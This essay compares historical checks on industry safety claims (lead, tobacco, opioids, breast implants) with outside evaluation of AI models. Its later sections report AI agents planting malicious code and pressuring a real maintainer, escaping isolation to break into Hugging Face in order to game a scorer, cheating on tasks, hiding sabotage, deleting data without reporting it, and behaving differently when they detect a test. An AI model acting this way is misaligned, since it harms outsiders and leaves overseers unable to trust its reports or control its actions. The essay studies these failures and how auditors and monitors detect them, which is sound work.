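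Different starting dates would change these figures. The count for lead starts in 1979 because, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, there was no convincing evidence before then that fairly low exposure reduced children's IQ. Counting from Patterson's 1965 article would put the health rule eight years after the evidence instead of six years before it. It is also hard to say when specialists agreed. A 1993 National Academy of Sciences report, quoted in LEAD Action News' *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (1994), concluded that lead affected the nervous system at exposures "formerly thought to be well within the safe range", but some researchers still disagreed.

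The order of events differed in each case. The government restricted leaded gasoline long before specialists agreed that low doses were harmful. With cigarettes, specialists agreed on the harm first, and the government did little for a long time afterward. Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading doctors before anyone had measured how often pain patients overdosed. The short delays for opioids are misleading because they are counted from a study that came late.

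### What would have happened without each force?

Without Patterson's work on lead pollution, lead would probably have left American gasoline at about the same time, because catalytic converters needed unleaded fuel and EPA deliberately kept his studies out of its health case. But people might have kept mistaking average blood lead levels for natural ones for much longer. That fits Needleman's description of Patterson as "the primary scientific force" in changing views of lead's toxicity.

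Bridbord and Hanson give more credit to the law. They think the federal government could hardly have regulated lead without the Clean Air Act and the new agencies of the early 1970s. Mielke stresses the converters. Philip Landrigan, whose research on people living near a Texas smelter informed EPA's rule, told Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, in 2001 that Herbert Needleman was "a key figure" in persuading the agency. Needleman's best-known study came out six years after the health rule, so it can't explain that rule, but the lead industry's later efforts to discredit it suggest that it mattered in the fights of the 1980s.

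The converters probably mattered most. Leaded fuel would still have disappeared without the health rule, only more slowly, as drivers scrapped their old cars. Without converters, carmakers would have had little reason to break with the lead producers, and EPA's only restriction on lead would have been a rule that four of nine appeals judges voted to strike down.

For cigarettes, nothing could have replaced the population studies. Experiments that painted cigarette tar on mice could not show how many smokers would die. Without the population studies, even the companies' own files would have been much less damaging, because some of the worst documents were employees' summaries of those studies. But the studies alone did little to change the law or smokers' habits.

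Historians and health researchers disagree more about the documents. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, credit the documents with a "paradigm shift". They argue that governments had until then treated tobacco companies as partners. Britain's first voluntary agreement with the industry, in 1972, put "health hints" on packets, such as advice to leave a long stub. A 1989 planning paper written for a major British company showed that the industry knew such agreements didn't work and used them to avoid real regulation. Gilmore and colleagues think the first research on the documents, published in 1995, helped start negotiations on a World Health Organization treaty, which now obliges governments to protect health policy from the industry.

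The dates support only part of this. Britain made packet warnings compulsory in 1991, four years before that research, because of a European directive that Margaret Thatcher's government had opposed. So the documents can't have started Britain's turn to regulation, though they made it much harder for companies to regain a say in policy. In the United States, cigarette sales per adult had peaked in 1963, so smoking would probably have declined even without the documents, but the states would have had a weaker case and might have settled for less.

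In the opioid case, the deaths of injured workers were necessary because they gave Gary Franklin his first reason to search Washington's insurance records for overdoses. But opioid deaths persuaded few doctors as long as Purdue could attribute them to abusers. Researchers could rebut that explanation only by comparing patients on different doses. The 2007 guilty plea seems to have mattered least, since opioid prescribing would probably have followed much the same path until 2012 without the prosecution.

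### Who paid for the evidence

Most of the money came from public bodies and charities. Britain's Medical Research Council funded Doll and Hill, the American Cancer Society ran Hammond and Horn's study, and the US Public Health Service supported Needleman's work on lead in teeth. Bridbord and Hanson say that research by government and independent scientists made it much easier for EPA to act, and that two of the National Institutes of Health and the CDC paid for most of it.

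Officials at Washington's insurance fund for injured workers already had the records, and they had a financial reason to find out whether opioids were doing harm, because the fund also paid for much of what happened to workers afterwards. Purdue had data too, but evidence of harm would have reduced its sales.

Patterson is an exception to this pattern. He had a substantial contract with the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, yet he became the oil companies' most awkward critic. Industry money doesn't guarantee a friendly result, but it does leave the researcher dependent on a sponsor who can stop paying.

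### What happened to Patterson

After Patterson's 1965 article, visitors from the Ethyl Corporation tried, as he put it, to "buy me out through research support". He responded with a lecture predicting that science would eventually shut down their operations. The Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute then each declined to renew a long-standing contract with him. Some trustees of Caltech, his university, tried to get him fired.

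Needleman's only source for this account is a letter Patterson wrote to him in August 1992, about 27 years after the article. Patterson knew which contracts he had lost, but he could only infer why. The oil industry's motive is easy to guess, but the Public Health Service had many reasons to drop a project, so its motive is less clear. The attempt to fire Patterson failed, and he stayed at Caltech for the rest of his career.

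There is better evidence about Patterson's exclusion from the National Academy of Sciences panel on airborne lead, because a journalist investigated the panel at the time. The academy also passed over John Goldsmith, Harry Schroeder and Tsaihwa Chow, who had all done important work on lead and considered it dangerous. An academy employee told *Science* magazine that Goldsmith and Schroeder might disrupt the panel's work. Nobody recorded a similar reason for leaving out Patterson.

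Needleman overstates when he writes that no member or consultant had worked on airborne lead, because his own list of consultants includes Chow and Robert Kehoe. The conflict of interest was still serious, because Gordon Stopps, a DuPont scientist who had long called tetraethyl lead harmless, had the job of writing two important sections, including one on the family of compounds that includes tetraethyl lead.

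### Herbert Needleman and the children's teeth

Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, had worked as a labourer at DuPont's Deepwater plant while in medical school. There he saw slow, silent older men whom tetraethyl lead had poisoned years before. As a doctor, he wanted to know whether much smaller amounts of lead harmed children who seemed healthy.

Blood tests were a poor measure of a child's past exposure to lead, because lead leaves the blood but builds up in bones and teeth. A child who swallowed lead at two might have a normal blood test at four. Needleman realised that he could measure past exposure painlessly from lost baby teeth. He used part of a $500 federal grant to pay Philadelphia schoolchildren silver half-dollars for their teeth, and reported in 1972 that inner-city children had more lead in them than suburban children.

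He then moved to Harvard and ran a larger study in Massachusetts. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979) compared 58 children whose teeth had high lead levels with 100 whose levels were low. Doctors had diagnosed none of them with lead poisoning. The high-lead group did worse on an IQ test, on measures of speech and sound processing, and on a test of attention. None of 39 other variables explained the differences. Teachers also rated the behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth the team had analysed, and reported more problems at higher lead levels.

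The published averages differed by about four and a half IQ points, though Pitt Med gives five or six. Nobody would notice such a gap in one child, but it matters across a population. On a standard IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of children score below 70. If everyone's score fell by 4.5 points, that share would rise to about 4.5%.

The obvious worry was confounding, because poor families are more likely to live with peeling paint and heavy traffic, and poverty can also lower a child's test scores. With only 58 children in the high-lead group, the result could change depending on which children were excluded and which background factors the analysis adjusted for.

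The lead industry's research organisation asked Needleman for his original data. He refused, though he shared them with other scientists, because he had seen industry technicians distort good data. His suspicion was understandable, but his refusal let the industry accuse him of withholding evidence, as its critics had accused it of doing for decades.

An EPA panel first concluded that Needleman's results "neither support nor refute" the idea that low or moderate lead exposure impaired children, according to a hostile article, Fox News' *Integrity in Science Award Is Neither*. Needleman and EPA's own analysts then reworked the data and again found the link with IQ, and the agency's advisers accepted the finding. Needleman's account of the affair, *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* (1992), quotes the favourable conclusion but omits the earlier one.

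### The misconduct charges

In 1990 the Justice Department asked Needleman to help with a lawsuit over lead pollution in Midvale, Utah. Two psychologists, Sandra Scarr and Claire Ernhart, were witnesses for the companies. Ernhart had received money from the industry's research organisation, and Scarr had sat on the panel that reviewed Needleman's work for EPA. They spent two days examining his computer printouts. The case settled before trial for $63 million.

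Scarr and Ernhart then wrote a long document accusing Needleman of unscientific conduct. Their main criticisms were that he had not controlled properly for confounders, had chosen the children in a biased way, and had run so many tests that some would suggest harm by chance. A lawyer at Hunton and Williams, a firm that had represented Ethyl and DuPont, sent the document to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH told the University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman by then worked, to investigate.

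Scientists usually argue in journals about questions like whether his analysis should have included the children's ages. That question was ordinary enough that Cherry used it to teach statistics students in *Modelling (Part 7)*. A government fraud investigator told Newsweek, in *Lead Lies and Data Tape*, that when a case depended on the choice of statistical model, "it gets real hard to believe a misconduct charge".

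In December 1991 a university panel reported no evidence of fraud, falsification or plagiarism, but said it could not rule out misrepresentation. The university planned to hold the next stage in private, but Needleman wanted it in public. The university agreed to hold it in public after the faculty voted unanimously to support him, nearly 400 scientists signed a petition, and he sued the university and NIH.

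At the hearing, on 13 and 14 April 1992, Needleman questioned his accusers himself. Ernhart said he should have included age in his model, although the IQ test already adjusted for it. He asked whether she had included age in her own 1981 study, and she replied that her study was irrelevant. He asked Scarr whether she was certain that he had knowingly selected children to get the result he wanted. She said he'd had the chance, but added, "I don't know what you did." She agreed that she had suspicions but no specific charge of misconduct.

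Needleman also produced a line of computer code, repeated 24 times in the printouts, that automatically excluded children with a head injury, a history of lead poisoning or another language at home. He considered this conclusive proof that he had fixed the criteria before the study began. The code shows that he applied the same rule to every child, but not when he chose it. Joel Schwartz, the EPA scientist who had compared blood lead with gasoline lead, provided a better answer. Education Week (1992) reported that he put 100 excluded children back into the analysis and found that Needleman's conclusions still held.

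On 20 May 1992 the hearing board unanimously found no evidence of misconduct. According to Pitt Med, it also called his conclusions robust, but told him to correct his published description of the study and let any interested scholar see the full data.

The federal Office of Research Integrity accepted the university's finding in 1994. Its *ORI Annual Report 1994* (1995) does not name cleared scientists, but one case summary closely matches Needleman's case. In that case, the office found that the researcher had reported his procedures inaccurately and misplotted three points on a graph that supported his hypothesis, but it did not consider this enough for a finding of misconduct. Sklaroff (1994), in *Health Column*, opened her news report by saying that Needleman had "misrepresented his work" and mentioned only two paragraphs later that the office had cleared him. A court dismissed Needleman's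 lawsuit in November 1994.

Scarr and Ernhart were right to point out the errors, but the errors did not change the result, which other researchers had replicated more than a dozen times by 1992. Ernhart remained unconvinced, and in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006) argued that a pooled analysis of seven later studies had not controlled well enough for family background.

It is still unclear who paid the lawyers for Scarr and Ernhart, Needleman's accusers. Needleman recalls newspaper reports of a trust fund whose contributors the two did not know. *Suppression of Environmental Science* (Kuehn, 2004) cites a report that one of them declined to identify the source, saying someone had asked her to keep it confidential. In either case, the people judging her evidence could not tell whether lead companies were paying her lawyers.

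The investigation consumed much of Needleman's time. Goodman's *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds* reports him as saying he had "no original ideas" while it lasted. Kuehn cites a 1996 federal survey in which 60% of scientists cleared of misconduct suffered at least one bad consequence, such as a lost promotion or reduced research support. Of those, 65% said the trouble continued after they were cleared. Kuehn also cites a survey in which half of the environmental epidemiologists had faced harassment over their findings, but only ten people answered it.

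Not everyone who challenged an industry suffered like this. Britain knighted both Doll and Hill. They worked for a powerful public body, and other teams soon found the same thing, so discrediting either man would have achieved little. The lead industry had fewer independent critics, so it had more to gain from discrediting each one.

### When the manufacturers were right

Leaded gasoline, cigarettes and opioids are famous cases because the industry was wrong about safety. They can therefore show how a false claim survives and what brings it down, but not how often industry reassurance is false.

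The same problem affects warning signs such as industry funding. Suppose 10 of 100 products are dangerous, and manufacturers paid for most of the safety research on all 10 of them and on 81 of the 90 safe ones. Only 10 of the 91 products with the warning sign are then dangerous. That is about 11%, barely above the 10% for all products. Industry funding is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it can't replace that evidence.

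The silicone breast implant case shows how much harm the other kind of error can do. In the 1980s and early 1990s, women with implants reported fatigue, joint pain and connective tissue diseases such as lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body. Some sued Dow Corning, the leading manufacturer, and obtained company documents showing that employees had worried about leaks and poor testing. Juries awarded millions of dollars. In 1992 the FDA restricted the implants because the manufacturers had not proved them safe. Dow Corning, facing thousands of lawsuits, filed for bankruptcy in May 1995.

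So visible illness, damaging documents, court verdicts and a cautious regulator all counted against the implants, as they eventually did against tobacco. But hardly anyone had compared women with implants to similar women without them. Marcia Angell, an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, pointed out that about a million American women had implants and roughly 1% of women have a connective tissue disease, so around 10,000 would have both by coincidence. Each of them would have good reason to suspect the implants.

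In June 1994 Sherine Gabriel and her colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published a comparison of 749 women with implants and 1,498 without. Five women in the first group and ten in the second developed a connective tissue disease, the same rate. The study was too small to exclude a moderate increase, but larger studies also found no substantial risk. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, reviewed the evidence and found no convincing link between the implants and disease elsewhere in the body.

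Scientists can face pressure from whichever side dislikes their results. Critics seized on the fact that some of Gabriel's funding came from a plastic surgeons' foundation. Lawyers for women suing the manufacturers also demanded so many of her team's records that she said it interfered with her research.

The manufacturers had still behaved badly by selling implants for decades without doing the studies that might have cleared them. The Institute of Medicine also found that ruptures, painful scarring and repeat operations were common. The 1999 review had answered one question about the implants but left others open. The FDA allowed silicone implants back on the general market in 2006, then warned in 2011 of a possible link to a rare lymphoma, which later evidence tied mainly to implants with a textured surface.

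Lawsuits and company documents could not have cleared the implants, because neither can show how often women without implants fall ill. A good safety check must be able to give either a favourable or an unfavourable result, and a favourable one means little unless the check could have detected the harm. The committee that cleared leaded gasoline in 1926 had studied only adults for a few months, so it could not have detected a slow effect on children. Gabriel's study might have missed a small increase in disease, but it would have detected a tenfold increase, like that of lung cancer among smokers.

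## Measuring an AI model from outside the company that built it

Clair Patterson could measure lead in Greenland ice without the Ethyl Corporation's permission. He had a spectrometer that no lead company controlled, an estimate of natural lead levels for comparison, and a laboratory clean enough to give reliable results. An outsider who wants to check how a commercial AI model behaves needs much the same things, but the developer owns the model and decides who may examine it.

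### Who can examine what

Anyone can send requests to a public AI model and read the answers. That is often enough to catch it misbehaving, but it gives an incomplete view. Developers put filters around their models to block some dangerous requests, so a tester may be measuring the filter rather than the model. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and ordinary users often see only a summary of it.

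Some organisations get much more access, notably the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Access | What an outsider can do with it | Who had it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Send requests and read answers | Anyone |
| Filters off, full reasoning visible | See what the model does without its filters, and the working it writes down | UK AISI, for models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
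| Internal documents and systems | Compare a company's claims with its own records | METR, under agreements with developers |
| Model weights (the internal numbers) | Study the model's workings and retrain it | Anyone, for open models; mainly the developers, for closed ones |
| Training records | Trace a behaviour back to what the model learned from | Mainly the developers |

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI could read the full reasoning of eight models and run them with the cybersecurity filters switched off (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). But they knew little about how the companies had trained the models, so they had only indirect evidence about why some models behaved badly.

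Open models, whose developers publish the weights, are easier to study. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Outsiders can therefore examine the internals of models that are not far behind the best ones, at least in cybersecurity. Their findings may not apply to a closed model that another company trained differently.

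METR has come closest to working inside a developer. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. According to Kanehiro Akinai's Japanese news report (2026), Anthropic can't veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

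Even preparing to share records can reveal a problem. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, and in July 2026 it reported three. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

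### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, a developer's argument that the danger from its own models is acceptably low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on several claims: its models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, the misalignment that staff know about should do little harm, and severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model unnoticed. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some of these claims were wrong.

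Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

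Their reason for agreeing matters for any later claim that alignment is solved. A model that reliably does what people intend might stay safe as it becomes more capable, but one that is safe only because it can't do much damage becomes more dangerous.

The METR researchers read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version can't see the examples, so they can't check whether METR interpreted them correctly.

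The review was a fairly light check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they assessed its argument and did not test the model themselves. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or black out parts of it, which recalls the contract that let General Motors approve the Bureau of Mines' papers in 1924. Anthropic did neither, and METR says it made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

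METR had much closer access to the evidence for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

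METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That could be a good safety reason, since a faster race might make AI more dangerous, but a company protecting its commercial lead would give the same reason. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to publish its own main conclusions. The evaluators learned more than they had known before, but everyone else has to rely more on their judgment because the redacted evidence can't be checked from outside.

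Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, too close to the company and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw unless a law requires the company to provide it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

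METR's record is better than this suggests. It had already written, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion in an earlier report from February 2026. But Patterson lost two contracts after his 1965 article, and nobody knows what METR would do if a harsh finding seemed likely to end its access.

Evaluators could reduce the need for trust by publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to believe that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could draw their own conclusions from the evidence (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, also thinks most talk of "verifying" safety is premature. She considers the companies' claims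 about losing control of AI too imprecise to verify or disprove.

### A sample that can recognise the laboratory

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when a chemist measures lead. Testers often leave clues, such as invented company names or an unusually easy chance to do something wrong. In one experiment, UK AISI ran the AI agent OpenClaw in a sealed-off part of its research system and tried to hide this location from it. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

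When a model recognizes a test, the result can be distorted in either direction. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than it normally would, and so look safer than it is. It may also behave worse if it thinks its surroundings are fake and nobody could get hurt, which makes it look more dangerous than it is.

Both problems complicated UK AISI's investigation of an incident in July 2026. The institute had asked Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left the model connected to the real internet and switched off the cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that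 no real-world harm resulted. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

During the attack, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. When a task becomes too long for a model to process at once, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added as many as sixteen pieces of information to this summary that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They then let the model continue the task and, separately, asked it about the attack.

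Once the researchers had added about four pieces of information, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet with all sixteen pieces, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also told it explicitly not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. A direct prohibition therefore made far more difference than facts that implied the attack was wrong.

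Five of the other six models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would do real harm. For three of those five, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear only with some wordings of the question. Anyone who had relied on interviewing the models would still have thought them safer than they were.

The researchers then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how widespread the behaviour was.

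| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
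| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. METR also worried about attributing safety to alignment when it came from limited capabilities.

The improvement among Anthropic's newer models is also hard to interpret. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in runs of the newer models, which attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at spotting a test.

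With GPT-6 Astra, the likely error was in the opposite direction, and the 32% could be too high. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have attacked less in a real setting. But the attacks still went beyond what the task allowed.

Patterson could clean his laboratory further and see whether his readings fell. Evaluators can similarly make a scenario more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But realism can be dangerous. The July test was realistic partly because the model could reach the real internet, which also let it target a real person. UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

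### Instruments that come from the manufacturers

Gray Swan, a security company, writes its own tests and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. In December 2026 it launched a public tracker that includes how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In an example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

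According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The gap between the best and worst models is too large to blame on chance, and the result is more credible because Gray Swan, rather than a developer, chose the questions. The ranking is probably more reliable than the rates, because a different set of scenarios could have produced more or less cheating from every model. Recognizing that they were being tested might also have lowered some models' rates more than others'. And because the questions are private, most outsiders can't check whether they are fair. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so the problem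 isn't limited to Gray Swan's tests.

Even an independent evaluator may depend on the companies' products, and a model that runs or grades a test could share blind spots with the model taking it. UK AISI used Opus 5 to run its simulated challenges, although Opus 5 was also one of the eight models tested. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that its wider scan had flagged. Using AI makes sense because people couldn't read that much, and UK AISI's results were still unfavorable to Anthropic.

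Evaluators also rely on models' written reasoning. In another study, UK AISI gave models a history of sabotage and examined the cases where they continued it. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless in 65% of those cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The researchers could see this mismatch only because they had access to the reasoning. But the reasoning is the model's own output, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how to verify it.

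If AI systems take over more alignment research, someone will have to judge which of it is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could do this. Experienced safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then scored the proposals again. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one had clearly scored higher. Fable 5, the best model in August 2026, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

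Random guessing would score 50% on average and would match or beat Fable 5's score on the 92 pairs about 4% of the time. Because several models took the test, the top score may be partly due to luck. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance, although both were among the strongest models at general tasks.

The human judgments were not a very reliable standard either. Agreement between researchers was only 53% before they discussed the proposals, and it reached 77% partly because Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments and pairs with a wide gap in scores. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers seemed to have had about ten minutes for each proposal, and that the model had little chance to think or look anything up. Models might do better with more time, but for now one model's opinion that an alignment method is promising is weak evidence.

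### Testing the auditors with planted flaws

Patterson added a known amount of lead to each sample to work out how much was already there. AI researchers can calibrate their methods in a loosely similar way by deliberately training a flaw into a model and checking whether other people can find it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and other species that biologists use because they are easy to study, as Transformer explains.

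In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit mistakes in the automatic systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model had learned that these systems favoured recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without being told what it had been trained to do, and three found out.

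The three teams that succeeded, 75% of the total, had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had neither. One flawed model and four teams are too few to establish a reliable detection rate, but the result suggests that public access may not be enough to find a well-hidden flaw.

Auditors need to know their detection rate to say how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model is flawed. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a serious hidden flaw. If auditors catch three in four of the flawed models and raise no false alarms, they flag 15 models and pass 85, of which five, or about 6%, are flawed. If they catch only one in five, they pass 96 models, of which 16, or about 17%, are flawed, only slightly below the original 20%.

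Even a large trial of this kind could be misleading, because a flaw that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops by accident. The lead that Patterson added, by contrast, blended with the lead already in the sample. Teams in an auditing game also have good reason to suspect a flaw, so they may look harder than people checking a new product.

Auditors can also miss a model's flaws if they use a tool built from that model. An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it in words. Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that each oracle tended to miss the fixation it had inherited but detected the other model's. Twenty more models, each with a secret word,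 showed the same pattern.

A company that builds its detector from its own model may miss the flaws that the two share. Patterson complained of much the same mistake among biologists, whose supposedly lead-free controls contained lead. A detector built from a model without flaws would avoid the problem, but nobody knows of a capable model that is certain to be free of them.

### Which meaning of "solved" could outsiders test?

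Outside tests at the end of 2026 could support narrow claims about today's models, such as that a particular model rarely cheats on a given set of tasks. They could also show that a model behaves badly, as they did for Mythos 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They could not confirm the modest reading of "solved", that today's models behave well in general, because nobody knows how much the best scores depend on models recognizing that they are being tested. Confirming it would take tests that models can't distinguish from ordinary work. It would also take auditors who had searched for many planted flaws, with access to weights and training records, to establish how much they usually miss.

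Supporting a claim that the remaining risk is below some limit would take far more data. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of a serious failure in every run. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 300 runs without a serious failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million such runs. Even at one failure in a million, a service that handled a billion tasks would produce about a thousand serious failures.

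This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, running more tests doesn't help. Testers also can't safely stage many of the catastrophes that matter most, so they would have to combine the test results with other evidence, such as how well safeguards stop a model that is deliberately trying to do harm.

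The stronger reading, that current methods will keep working for far more capable models, is the hardest to test because those models don't exist yet. Outsiders could at least check how well developers predict their own models' behavior. Before training a new model, a developer would publish how often it expected the model to fail a set of secret tests, and an outside body would run those tests after training. A long run of accurate predictions would be some evidence for the claim, though the predictions could still suddenly fail when models became much more capable than people.

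Outsiders could study that problem more directly by planting flaws in increasingly capable models and letting the auditors use only weaker models to help find them. People overseeing a superhuman system would be at a similar disadvantage. The stronger claim would become more credible if auditors kept finding the flaws as the gap in ability widened. If they found fewer, the results could suggest how large a gap the methods can handle.

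## Counting AI failures, and what visible incidents can teach

Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill were able to measure smokers' death rates without help from cigarette makers. They mailed doctors a questionnaire about smoking, then used death certificates to track who died. AI models can leave much fuller records, because a developer can save a transcript of each task. But developers keep most of those transcripts to themselves, so nobody outside can yet run a similar study of AI failures.

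### What a failure rate needs

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, so calculating one requires defining failure and counting both failures and uses. Finding out what causes the failures also requires comparable groups, such as smokers and non-smokers.

| | British doctors' study | AI models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of failure | Death from lung cancer | Laws, companies and evaluators each use their own |
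| Count | Death certificates | Company transcripts, plus public lists of known incidents |
| Number to divide by | About 41,000 doctors who replied | The companies' usage records |
| Comparable groups | Doctors who smoked heavily, lightly or not at all | Developers can create them at will; outsiders can compare public models |

Outsiders mostly have lists of incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, can include a failure only if somebody notices and discloses it. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. A list doesn't show how many runs produced those failures, and dozens would be alarming in a thousand runs but very few in a billion. Health officials had the same problem with opioids when they could count some of the deaths but not the patients. METR now wants companies to log incidents systematically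 and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

AI is much easier to study than smoking in one respect. Researchers could not decide at random who smoked, so they could not run an experiment to rule out R. A. Fisher's suggestion that a hidden gene caused both smoking and lung cancer. A developer can give the same task to thousands of copies of a model and assign a safeguard to half of them at random. If the two halves fail at clearly different rates, the safeguard is almost certainly the reason.

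### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own using software tools. For the test, the company reduced its usual safeguards and tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The agents got around the isolation, cooperated through an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

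METR and Redwood Research investigated using about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The reason they wrote down most often was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had found a way to cheat within hours, but they thought the scorer might reject a correct answer without a genuine solution behind it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

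Some agents saw what was on the board and left, and one described it as "clearly unethical". Another had similar misgivings but went ahead after a fellow agent posted permission it had no authority to give.

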